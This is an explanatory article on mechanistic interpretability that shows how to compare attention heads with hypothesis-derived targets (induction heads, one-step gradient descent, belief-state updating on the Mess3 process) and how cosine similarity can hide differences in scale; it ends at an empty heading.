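# Checking attention heads against derived targets, and how cosine similarity can mislead

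## What does it mean to check an attention head against a derived target?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from its final value at a position. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head adds a weighted sum of vectors that it computes from the positions it can see, which in a language model are the current position and the earlier ones.

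Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). In much of the work on attention heads, a researcher sees which positions a head weights heavily and then finds a description that fits. Alternatively, the researcher can start with a hypothesis about what the head computes, use a formula to derive what it should output on a given sequence, and measure how close the trained head comes. This predicted output is the derived target. It depends on the hypothesis and the input sequence but not on the trained head, so the head can fail to match it. For example, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, used the theory of optimal prediction to derive the attention weights and vectors that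 a small transformer should learn on sequences from a simple random process, and then looked for them in the trained network.

### The output of a head

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the calculation into three steps. The head multiplies the residual stream at each visible position by a value matrix, W_V. It adds up the results, giving each position its own weight. Then it multiplies the sum by an output matrix, W_O, which turns the sum into a vector of the residual stream's size. Multiplication by a matrix commutes with taking a weighted sum, so one can just as well apply both matrices first and add last:

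h(d) = Σ A(d, s) · v(s), with v(s) = W_O W_V x(s), summed over all source positions s up to d

Here x(s) is the residual stream at source position s, and h(d) is the head output, the vector that the head adds at destination position d. The number A(d, s) is the attention weight of d on s. To get it, the head multiplies x(d) by a query matrix and x(s) by a key matrix and takes the dot product of the two results. A softmax then turns the dot products for all visible positions into positive weights that sum to one. The full set of weights is the attention pattern. The vector v(s) is the value vector, what the head writes for position s before weighting. (Some papers keep that name for the shorter vector W_V x(s) and call v(s) the OV vector.)

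A head's attention pattern and value vectors come from different matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what information reaches the destination.

Take a head with three visible positions and vectors of only two numbers. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The head output is

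0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1) + 0.2 · (1, 1) = (0.7, 0.5)

Now suppose the hypothesis predicts (0.6, 0.6). The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The dot product here is 0.72 and the lengths are about 0.860 and 0.849, so the cosine is 0.986. The straight-line distance between output and target is 0.14.

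The error is about a sixth of the length of the head output, even though the cosine similarity is 0.986, which is close to perfect. The output's first coordinate is larger than its second, while the target's two coordinates are equal. A target of (6, 6) would also score 0.986, because cosine similarity ignores length.

### Steps of the procedure

1. State the hypothesis precisely enough to compute with. "This head continues repeated phrases" is too loose, since two people could derive different vectors from it.

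2. Derive the target for each sequence. If the formula leaves something open, such as an overall scale, the researcher has to say whether theory supplies the missing number or a fit to the trained head does. Every fitted number makes agreement easier to get.

3. Choose where to read the head. Before the output matrix, the head's result is a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. After it, the result has the size of the residual stream. The target has to live in the same space, and the choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose an output matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) to (1, −0.1). Two vectors with a cosine of 0 before the matrix then have a cosine of 0.98 after it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which compares heads' outputs across prompts by cosine, reads them before the output matrix. Later layers receive only what comes out after it.

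4. Choose the sequences, and the positions within them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at heads of the model Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text and found that their behaviour there rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. Earlier work had identified one of the heads as computing the width of a line of text. It also links the two halves of a split year (1 and 776) and the pieces of long words.

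5. Score each sequence, by cosine similarity or some other measure.

6. Aggregate the scores, usually into a mean, and keep the spread.

7. Compare the result with a baseline: the score that turns up when the hypothesis cannot be true.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of how a language model assembles words that arrive as two tokens, shows how much the read point and the baseline matter. It compares two real outputs rather than an output and a derived target, but the arithmetic is the same. For 6,254 pairs of words with the same first token, the study measured the cosine between one early layer's attention outputs at the second token. The baseline was the same measurement for pairs whose first tokens differ. With all the layer's heads summed, the baseline was 0.739. For three important heads read one at a time, it was between 0.144 and 0.231, while pairs with a shared first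 token scored between 0.834 and 0.998. A cosine of 0.8 would therefore be only slightly above the baseline for the whole layer, but far above it for any of those three heads.

### The simplest target: an idealised induction head

Elhage and colleagues found heads in small trained transformers that they named induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head copies the token that came after the earlier occurrence. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines this behavior as an exact function. For each position, the function finds the last earlier occurrence of the same token and returns the token right after it, or a null symbol if there is no earlier occurrence.

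In the sequence a b c a d a, the answer at position 6 is d, because the previous a is at position 4 and d follows it. The answer is b at position 4 and the null symbol at the other four positions.

The target attention pattern at position 6 is therefore a weight of 1 on position 5 and 0 everywhere else. To set a target for the output, the researcher must also choose a vector to represent "d". If they use the head's own value vector at position 5, the score tests only whether the weights fall in the right place, because the head could write anything for d and still match. A stricter choice is d's unembedding vector, the direction in the residual stream that raises the model's score for d as the next token. The comparison then also tests whether the head copies d.

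Null positions, where the current token has no earlier occurrence, need handling too. Elhage and colleagues observed that trained induction heads put their attention on the first token in this case and do nothing. The natural target is the zero vector, but cosine similarity with the zero vector is undefined because its length is zero. The researcher has to leave those positions out or check separately that the head's output is close to zero.

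The exact definition of the target matters, even for a function this simple. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) defines an induction head that uses all earlier occurrences of the current token, whereas Sanford and colleagues use only the last. At position 6 of the example, a head of the first kind could put half its weight on b and half on d. If the vectors for b and d are perpendicular and equally long, the same output has a cosine of 0.71 with the "last occurrence" target and 1 with the "all occurrences" target. A middling score like 0.71 may therefore mean that the hypothesis is nearly right but one part of it is wrong.

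An induction head also depends on a head in an earlier layer. It must attend to the position whose *preceding* token matches the current token, but a single head computes each attention score only from the vectors at the two positions involved. In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues describe, the earlier head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's residual stream, and the induction head uses this information in its keys. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if its size (heads times vector dimension times bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, a size that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough. An induction head may therefore score poorly on the check because the earlier head supplied the wrong information.

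### Scoring the pattern and scoring the output

Many published scores for induction heads use only the attention pattern. Luger and colleagues average the attention weight a head gives, on ordinary text, to the tokens that literal induction would pick out. Elhage and colleagues inspected attention patterns on random tokens repeated three times, where only the repetition can guide the head. Pattern scores are easy to derive because they need no vector for the copied token.

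Attention weights don't fully determine a head's output, though, because it also depends on the value vectors. A weight of 0.9 on a position with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing, and Elhage and colleagues note that heads sometimes attend to such a position when nothing matches. They therefore plot attention patterns with each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. The vector's direction also matters. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) describe a model that has to answer "Yuki" from a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" and adds roughly nothing to the score of the right answer. Another puts only 0.08 there and adds 1.3.

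Gema and colleagues ranked the heads in Qwen3-8B by what they write and disabled the top 50, which reduced a measure of answer quality from 0.401 to 0. Using the best existing attention-based ranking instead reduced it only to 0.292. Part of that gap came from other differences between the methods. When the team changed only the quantity used for ranking, from written output to attention weight, the score fell to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, one of the six models, ranking by attention weight did more damage than ranking by output. So outputs carry information that attention patterns lack, but how much it helps varies by model.

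Conversely, a head can have the wrong attention pattern but the right output. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a first-layer head that spreads its weight over every copy of the current token, for example every " Democratic" in the text. Its pattern scores badly against the hypothesis that it attends to its own position. But all copies of a token have the same value vector in the first layer, so the head's output is the same as if it did attend to its own position.

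Sometimes the pattern target is too narrow. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". A score for literal induction counts this as a miss because "gleam" has not occurred before. The head matches on sound and then copies exactly as a literal induction head would.

### Three claims that a score may have to support

The weakest claim is that the head's output agrees with the target's on the sequences tested, at the chosen read point and under the chosen measure. A high score well above the baseline directly supports this claim.

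A stronger claim is that the head carries out the same computation as the hypothesis, by the same steps. The causal scrubbing post shows that this can be far from true even when the match is good. It studies a two-layer model in which two heads have the attention patterns of induction heads. Feeding those two heads an unrelated sequence raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction should help. The researchers then restored only the paths named in the standard account: the current token for the query, the earlier head's copy of the preceding token for the key, and the attended token for the value. This recovered 35% of the difference. A wider hypothesis, which included the last three tokens and several more first-layer heads, recovered 86%. The heads do perform induction, but they use much more information than the standard account includes.

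The remaining claim is that the model relies on the computation. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. For Llama-3B, the best program for each head overlapped with the real pattern by 79% on average. They then replaced the heads with the programs, starting with the best matches. In another model, TinyLlama-1.1B, deleting the best-matched heads did no more harm than replacing them, up to roughly a quarter of all heads. The model could nearly do without these heads, even though their patterns were the easiest to predict. Hayes and colleagues take them to be largely attention sinks, which put their attention weight on some default token and contribute little.

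How much a model relies on its induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing the output of all induction heads brought models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters down to chance on synthetic sequences, while zeroing as many other heads had little effect. For few-shot learning, where the model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that removing induction heads hurts performance barely more than removing random heads.

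Evidence that a model relies on a head also doesn't settle what the head computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same drop in performance after an intervention can fit several accounts of a component's role. They propose deriving from each account, before intervening, which later quantities should change and which should not.

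## How does the check work for a head that performs one step of gradient descent?

In-context learning means improving at a task from examples in the prompt, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that attention layers do this by running gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network, on those examples. The paper first appeared in 2022 and used very small networks, and other researchers have since proved some of the results it supported only with measurements. It is still a good example because the hypothesis determines the head's output except for one number, the learning rate.

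Each sequence in the main experiments is a small regression problem. A hidden vector w turns each input x_i into a label y_i = w · x_i. The network receives N inputs with their labels and then a test input, x_test, whose label it has to predict. Because w is different for every sequence, the network can't store the answer in its weights and has to compute the prediction from the examples.

The head uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The attention weight of one position on another is therefore the dot product of a query and a key, so it can be negative, and the weights need not sum to one. Each token joins an input to its label, so position i holds (x_i, y_i). The last position holds (x_test, 0), where the 0 is a placeholder for the answer.

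Ordinary text doesn't come with each input and its label already joined in one token. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer network the inputs and labels as separate tokens, its loss (average squared error) fell to the level reached by one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the next token. They take this as evidence that the first layer joins the pairs and the second performs the gradient step.

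### Deriving the target

Suppose we fit a linear model, which predicts W · x for an input x, to the N examples. Its squared-error loss is

L(W) = 1/(2N) · Σ (W · x_i − y_i)²

and the gradient of that loss is (1/N) Σ (W · x_i − y_i) x_i. If we start from W = 0, the gradient is −(1/N) Σ y_i x_i. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, so after one step the model is

w₁ = (η/N) · Σ y_i x_i

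and its prediction for the test input is

ŷ = w₁ · x_test = (η/N) · Σ y_i (x_i · x_test)

This is a weighted sum over positions, which is the form of a head output. To make a head compute it, choose query and key matrices that keep the input part of each token and erase the label. The attention weight of the test position on position i is then x_i · x_test. Choose value and output matrices that erase the input, keep the label and multiply it by η/N. The value vector of position i is then zero except in the label slot, where it is (η/N) y_i. The test position adds nothing to the sum because its own label slot holds 0. (In the original construction the head writes the negative of this sum, and the final readout flips the sign.)

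Take the point (1, 0) with label 2 and the point (0, 1) with label −1, a learning rate of 1, and the test input (1, 1). Both dot products with the test input are 1, so

ŷ = ½ · (2 · 1 + (−1) · 1) = 0.5

The hidden vector behind these labels is (2, −1), so the right answer is 1. The target is still 0.5, because the hypothesis is that the head takes one gradient step, and one step with this learning rate gets only halfway to 1.

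The prediction is a single number, and the cosine similarity of two numbers is always 1 or −1, depending on whether their signs agree. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore compute the cosine similarity between the heads' sensitivities, the vectors of derivatives of the prediction with respect to each coordinate of the test input. The prediction is linear in the test input, so the sensitivity is w₁, which in the example is ½ · (2, −1) = (1, −0.5). Two heads with equal sensitivities on a sequence would make the same prediction for any test input placed at its end.

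Halving the learning rate changes the sensitivity to (0.5, −0.25) and the prediction to 0.25, half of what it should be. The distance between the two sensitivities is 0.56, but their cosine is still 1, so the cosine gives no information about the learning rate, the one number the hypothesis doesn't specify.

Because cosine similarity ignores length, it can also fail to distinguish two algorithms. Normalised gradient descent steps in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent but rescales the step's length. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives weights that let a transformer run the normalised version. After a single step from zero, the cosine between the two algorithms' results is exactly 1.

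### The trained head against the construction

In the main experiment, each input has 10 coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and each sequence has 10 context points. The labels are single numbers without noise. The researchers trained a single linear head on fresh batches of 2,048 sequences, with five random seeds. For the constructed head, they searched for the learning rate with the lowest loss on 10,000 sequences. They fitted this free number to the task, so no part of the target depends on the trained head.

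They then ran both heads on 10,000 validation sequences and averaged three quantities:

- the distance between the two predictions
- the cosine similarity of the two sensitivities
- the distance between the two sensitivities

During training, the cosine rose almost to 1, both distances fell close to 0, and the trained head's loss fell to that of the gradient step. The distances are needed because the cosine doesn't measure differences in length. A trained head with half the right learning rate would have had a cosine of 1, but a sensitivity distance equal to half the target's length.

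This agreement is informative because one gradient step solves the task poorly. Even at the best learning rate, which is about 1.5 for inputs of this kind, the step leaves about half of the variance of the labels unexplained. An exact solver would make no error, since ten noiseless examples are enough to determine ten unknowns. Because the trained head agrees with gradient descent, it makes nearly the same mistakes. This is much stronger evidence than shared correct answers would be, since any two good solutions give similar answers.

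The result also depends on when in training the check is run. In ten runs with different seeds, some single heads made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped. A hypothesis that fits the finished head well would have failed a check during that plateau. Layers with two heads trained quickly and reliably.

### Tests beyond the three measures

Von Oswald and colleagues did not think these measures settled whether the underlying algorithms were the same. All three measures come from sequences like those in training, where two different rules might happen to agree, so the researchers ran three more tests.

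The check compares the trained head's weights with weights constructed to perform one step of gradient descent. Only two matrix products affect the output of a linear head, the query–key product and the value–output product. Multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the trained and constructed weights can differ even when the two heads compute the same thing. To remove this difference, the researchers divided the trained query–key product by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplied the value–output product by the same number. They then built a third head from the midpoint between the trained and constructed weights, and it had the same loss as the other two. If the trained head had reached similar outputs through very different weights, the midpoint would probably have done worse. On visual inspection, the rescaled matrices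 also looked like the constructed ones.

In another test, the researchers multiplied the range of the inputs, or the hidden vector, by a factor α that was 1 throughout training. If every input grows by a factor of α, the labels do too, so each term y_i (x_i · x_test) in a gradient step with a fixed learning rate grows by α³, while the right answer grows only by α. In the small example, doubling the inputs changes the labels to 4 and −2 and raises the prediction from 0.5 to 4, while the right answer rises only from 1 to 2. A head that solved the regression exactly would stay accurate, but the trained head got worse along with gradient descent, as expected if the head performs a gradient step.

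Scaling the hidden vector by α is a weaker test. The labels, the prediction and the right answer are all multiplied by α, as they would be for any rule that is linear in the labels. The researchers also tried inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which appeared in training, and the trained head again behaved much like gradient descent.

The remaining test applied each head repeatedly, as one would repeat a gradient step. Without adjustment, both heads soon diverged because training and the search had tuned them for a single step. When every update was multiplied by a damping factor of 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions. At other damping strengths, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained head, so the two are not perfectly interchangeable.

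The midpoint test would detect a head that gets the same outputs from different weights, and the test with changed inputs would detect one that matches gradient descent only on data like its training data. Together they are good evidence that this head takes a gradient step, at least approximately.

### Why the match is so close

Three papers from 2023 show that a single linear head can do no better than take one gradient step. The most direct proof is in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023), which assumes Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction and allows noise in the labels. Under these assumptions, any weights that minimise the expected loss implement exactly one gradient step from zero, with a specific learning rate.

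The head's prediction is linear in the test input, so the head has an implied weight vector for each sequence. The paper shows that the expected loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between this vector and the ridge regression solution, the best possible estimate of w from noisy examples. The head can't compute that solution because ridge regression needs the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs, and a linear head can only add up products of inputs and labels.

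Rotating all the inputs or flipping the sign of every label leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged. Because of these symmetries, replacing the ridge solution with η Σ y_i x_i doesn't change the gradient of the loss at any setting of the head's weights. The loss is therefore also a constant plus the average squared distance from a gradient step. It is lowest when that distance is zero, and the construction shows that a head can achieve this.

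Von Oswald and colleagues drew their inputs from a cube, which is not symmetric under all rotations, so the theorem as stated does not cover their experiment. However, the proof should still work for inputs whose distribution is unchanged by swapping coordinates and flipping their signs, as is the case for a cube.

That an optimum exists does not mean that training finds it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that it does, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps and suitable starting weights. They also calculated the final weights. For Gaussian inputs with d coordinates and variance 1, the head ends up with the learning rate

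η = 1 / (1 + (d + 1)/N)

or about 0.48 when d and N are both 10. In this setting theory supplies even the last free number, and a researcher can check the trained head against a target with nothing left to fit.

Given the proofs that the gradient step is the best this architecture can do, a cosine near 1 mainly confirms that training worked and is no longer a surprising discovery about how transformers learn. Von Oswald and colleagues saw a hint of this when heads trained on a small, fixed set of sequences also came out close to the construction. They attributed this to a strong bias of the linear layer towards gradient descent.

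A match doesn't reveal much about the task either. Mahankali and colleagues also considered labels from a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. The best linear head still takes a gradient step for *linear* regression, because its architecture cannot use the nonlinear structure.

The distribution of the inputs matters much more. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) allows the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. The optimal head then takes a preconditioned step, meaning it multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix. For long prompts, this matrix is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, so it shrinks the gradient most in the directions where the inputs vary most. For short prompts, an extra term makes the step smaller.

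Using the plain gradient step as the target would give a misleading score here. Suppose the first input coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the hidden vector is (1, 1). With a very long prompt, the plain step points along (4, 1), while the optimal head's sensitivity points along (1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.86, even though the head performs its gradient step perfectly.

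### Extensions and limits

The preconditioning matrix is part of the head's weights, so it suits only the input distribution seen in training. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained head works well with new kinds of labels and with unusual test inputs at the end of a long prompt. It fails when the context inputs come from a distribution with a different covariance, and training on prompts with many different covariances does not fix this. In their experiments, large transformers with softmax attention handled such changes better, so these models probably do more than a single fixed gradient step.

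*Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves a stronger negative result for data that combine several modalities. For any fixed weights, the prediction of a single linear self-attention layer has zero probability of converging to the right answer as the prompt grows.

*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) examines which parts of a nonlinear task a linear attention block can extract from the prompt and which the rest of the network has to supply. Zhang and colleagues' formula already gives part of the answer, since with long prompts the head's prediction approaches that of the best linear fit and so misses anything a linear fit can't capture.

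Other components can also shift the target. In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024), a linear attention layer followed by a linear MLP (the part of a transformer that processes each position separately) can start its gradient step from a learned vector instead of zero. For stacks of linear layers, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) predicts the final loss well from one gradient step per layer.

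The construction also carries over to classification. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) replaces each label with a vector that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A linear classifier with zero weights gives all classes equal probability, so its first gradient step adds up the same products of labels and inputs as before, plus a term that is identical for all classes and does not affect the predicted probabilities. The target is again (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_test), now with one score per class.

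The same three measures were computed over 100 sequences for a linear head trained with five classes, 100 context points and five-dimensional inputs, and the cosine again approached 1. Scatter plots of 512 individual sequences compare the trained head with the gradient step on loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy of the prediction. The points lie close to the diagonal, which rules out large errors on different sequences cancelling out in an average.

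This may explain little about real language models. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) restates the construction but warns against using it to explain in-context learning in practical transformers, which violate its assumptions. Von Oswald and colleagues also expected their linear results to cover only a limited part of a more complex process.

The missing softmax is the most obvious violation. When von Oswald and colleagues put it back, a single head could no longer match the loss of a gradient step, and its sensitivities agreed less well with the target. Two softmax heads did much better because unwanted terms in their query–key products had opposite signs and nearly cancelled. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) likewise reports that trained softmax heads form a positive and a negative group.

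Longer prompts also help. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, with enough examples in the prompt, a softmax layer trained on linear regression gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, much as a linear layer does.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) goes further and concludes that a single softmax head *is* one step of gradient descent. In its theorem, the cosine between the head's output and the step tends to 1 as the prompt grows. But the output also has a separate scale factor that depends on the query, so the theorem doesn't establish that the output and the step have the same length, just as the cosine didn't detect the change in length when we halved the learning rate.

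## How is a target derived for an ordinary softmax head?

The gradient-descent construction leaves out the softmax, but Piotrowski and colleagues kept it. They trained small transformers to predict the next token of a random process for which the best possible prediction can be calculated exactly. Then they worked out how much of that calculation a single head could do and used that as the target.

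### Mess3 and belief states

The process is a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Mess3, the family of models used here, has three states (A, B and C), three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and two parameters, x and α. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. The resulting state then emits its most likely token (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

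When x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, one of the settings Piotrowski and colleagues used, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7. State A emits a 0 with probability 0.6, and a 1 or a 2 with probability 0.2 each.

To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer needs only a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Before any token arrives, the belief state is the stationary distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is how often the process visits each state in the long run. The three probabilities sum to one, so every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the hidden state is A, B or C. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle.

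### Why exact updating is recursive

The post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* explains the exact update as repeated use of Bayes' rule, where the belief after one token is the prior for the next. Suppose the tokens are 0 and then 1. The first token is three times as likely under A as under B or C, so the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Before the second token, the hidden state may move. The probability of A falls to 0.7 · 0.6 + 0.15 · 0.4 = 0.48, and those of B and C rise to 0.26 each. The likelihoods of a 1 under the three states are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), and dividing by the total, 0.304, gives the new belief (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

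That division is the problem for an attention head, because the total depends on both tokens, so the effect of the second token depends on the first. A 1 raises the probability of B by 0.267 if it is the first token, but only by 0.218 after a long run of 1s. In the first layer, the value vector at a source position depends only on the position and the token there. The head can scale this vector and add it to others, but it can't recompute it based on other tokens.

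### The version that one head can compute

Piotrowski and colleagues therefore ask what each token would tell the observer on its own. A single 0 changes the belief from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a shift of

δ(0) = (0.267, −0.133, −0.133)

The shifts for tokens 1 and 2 are the same numbers in a different order.

This information becomes less informative about the hidden state as the state changes. If a state has probability p now, its probability one step later is (1 − 2x)p + x(1 − p) = x + (1 − 3x)p. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the probability and 1/3 by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 here. After n steps, a token's shift has shrunk to 0.55ⁿ of its original size. The factor 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and the eigenvalues of other processes give their decay rates in the same way.

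Adding the faded shifts to the stationary belief gives the constrained belief at position d:

r(d) = π + Σ (1 − 3x)^(d−s) · δ(z_s), summed over all positions s up to d

where π is the stationary belief and z_s is the token at position s. This has the form of a head output, because each source contributes a vector that depends on its token, times a weight that depends on its distance. For the tokens 0 and 1, the earlier shift shrinks by one step and the later one counts in full:

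(0.333, 0.333, 0.333) + 0.55 · (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) + (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133) = (0.347, 0.527, 0.127)

The exact belief was (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The constrained belief differs because it treats each token as if it were the only evidence, and so counts some information twice. After a long run of 0s, the exact belief in A levels off at 0.818, but the constrained belief in A climbs to 0.926.

This difference barely affects cosine similarity. If we subtract π from both beliefs, the cosine between the constrained and exact versions is 0.989 for the sequence 0, 1 and 0.995 for 0, 1, 2. For a run of identical tokens it is exactly 1, because both shifts point at the same corner. So at these settings, a trained head could have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the constrained target and about the same with full Bayesian updating. The difference is easier to see in a plot of all sequences, where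 the two rules produce different fractals.

### Two formulas for the same shift

Piotrowski and colleagues write the single-token shift in two ways and treat them as equivalent for Mess3, but they give different numbers. The form used above is Bayes' rule. The other computes, for each starting state, the probability of being in each state after emitting a 0, then averages the three resulting distributions equally. In matrix terms, it rescales every row of the transition matrix for token 0 to sum to one. The probability of being in A after emitting a 0 is 0.875 when starting from A and 0.346 when starting from B or C. The equal average is 0.522, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.6.

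Equal averaging ignores the evidence the token gives about the starting state. A 0 raises the probability that the process was already in A to 0.48, leaving 0.26 for each of the other two states. Weighting the three answers by these probabilities gives 0.6 again.

With the row-normalised form, the shift for a 0 is (0.189, −0.095, −0.095), which is parallel to the Bayes shift but 0.71 times as long. For the tokens 0 and 1, the constrained belief becomes (0.343, 0.470, 0.187). Every shift shrinks by the same factor, so the two targets, with π subtracted, have a cosine of 1 on every possible sequence. A researcher who scores a head by this cosine will therefore get the same result with either formula.

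Comparing lengths would reveal the factor of 0.71 only if the theory also fixed the scale. It doesn't here, because the target is a point in a triangle and the head's output is a vector of 64 numbers. To compare them, Piotrowski and colleagues assume that some linear map takes the residual stream to the plane of the triangle. The theory doesn't fix the scale of that map, so the map can absorb the factor.

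### Predictions for each part of the head

The main experiments used one-layer transformers with a residual stream of width 64, learned position embeddings and one or two heads. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair of x and α on about 15 million tokens, then recorded its activations on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 88,572 such sequences. Each is included once, so rare sequences count as much as common ones.

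They call the link between the formula and the trained head an ansatz, an educated guess adopted to test its consequences. Proofs showed that a gradient step was the best the linear head in the previous section could do, but no such proof supports this formula, and it isn't the most accurate sum of its kind. For two tokens at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the weights with the smallest average squared error are about 0.96 for the later token and 0.47 for the earlier one. These are lower than the formula's 1 and 0.55 because they correct for the double counting. Training could have favoured something else, so an attention pattern that decays by 0.55 per step is informative.

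Piotrowski and colleagues matched the formula to the head's equation term by term. This gives separate predictions for the attention pattern, the value vectors and the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the layer), rather than only for the total output.

The attention weight on a given source should be multiplied by 1 − 3x each time the destination moves one position further away, whatever the tokens are. In the model trained with x = 0.15, the weights fell off roughly as 0.55ⁿ with distance n and depended very little on the tokens. The predicted rate comes from theory and changes with x, so this prediction could easily have failed.

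Each value vector should be parallel to the shift δ for its token, with a length inversely proportional to the attention weight it receives. For example, if a source must contribute 0.55 · δ to the next position and receives a weight of 0.25 from it, the value vector must be 0.55 / 0.25 = 2.2 times δ. The trained value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, one per token. The second position gave the first an unusually large weight, and the first position's value vectors were correspondingly shorter.

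**Embeddings.** The current token reaches the destination by two routes. Its embedding is already in the residual stream, and the head adds attention-weighted information from the same position. Together they should equal δ. If A(m, m) is the attention that position m gives itself and A(m+1, m) is the attention it gets from the next position, then the embedding should be

(1 − 0.55 · A(m, m) / A(m+1, m)) · δ

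When the decay of 0.55 per step continues up to the current position, the bracketed term is zero and the head supplies the whole shift. The observed embeddings did lie close to the origin.

They also lay along the predicted line, but in the first two positions they pointed in the opposite direction, so a cosine there would be −1 instead of 1. Piotrowski and colleagues report this failure and say they do not yet understand it.

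The formulas for the value vectors and embeddings contain attention weights, which the researchers took from the trained head. The theory therefore predicts how the weights, value vectors and embeddings are related, but not every number in advance. This test is weaker than one whose target is computed without using the head, but a head can still fail it.

The direction of the value vectors is probably the weakest evidence of the three. Mess3 is symmetric in its three tokens, so almost any sensible solution would place three clusters at equal angles around a centre. A freely chosen linear map can also send any three vectors that sum to zero exactly onto the three predicted shifts, unless the vectors all lie on one line. High cosine similarities are also more likely by chance in two dimensions than in 64.

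### When one head is not enough

If x is greater than 1/3, the process is more likely to jump to any particular other state than to stay where it is, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the factor is −0.5, so a token's influence is 1 when it appears, then −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 over the next three steps. A 0 token is therefore evidence for A when it appears, against A one step later, and for A again the step after that.

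A single softmax head can't produce this sequence, because its weights are never negative and each source's value vector is the same for every destination. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would need a second head. One head could handle the even distances, with value vectors pointing towards each token's corner, and the other could handle the odd distances, with value vectors pointing the opposite way. Within each head, the weights would be multiplied by 0.25 every two steps.

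With one head at x = 0.5, the trained model learned a distorted version of the belief geometry and predicted the next token less well. With two heads, its predictions were close to optimal, and the heads' value vectors pointed in opposite directions. This result is the hardest of all to attribute to a flexible comparison, because the theory predicted in advance the value of x at which one head would stop being enough.

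However, the formula fixes only the difference between the two heads' contributions. If both heads' weighted contributions at some distance increase by the same amount, the total stays the same because their value vectors point in opposite directions. A head that scores badly against the even-distance target may therefore still be half of a pair that computes the constrained belief perfectly, so it is safer to compare the target with the sum of both heads.

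### How good is the match?

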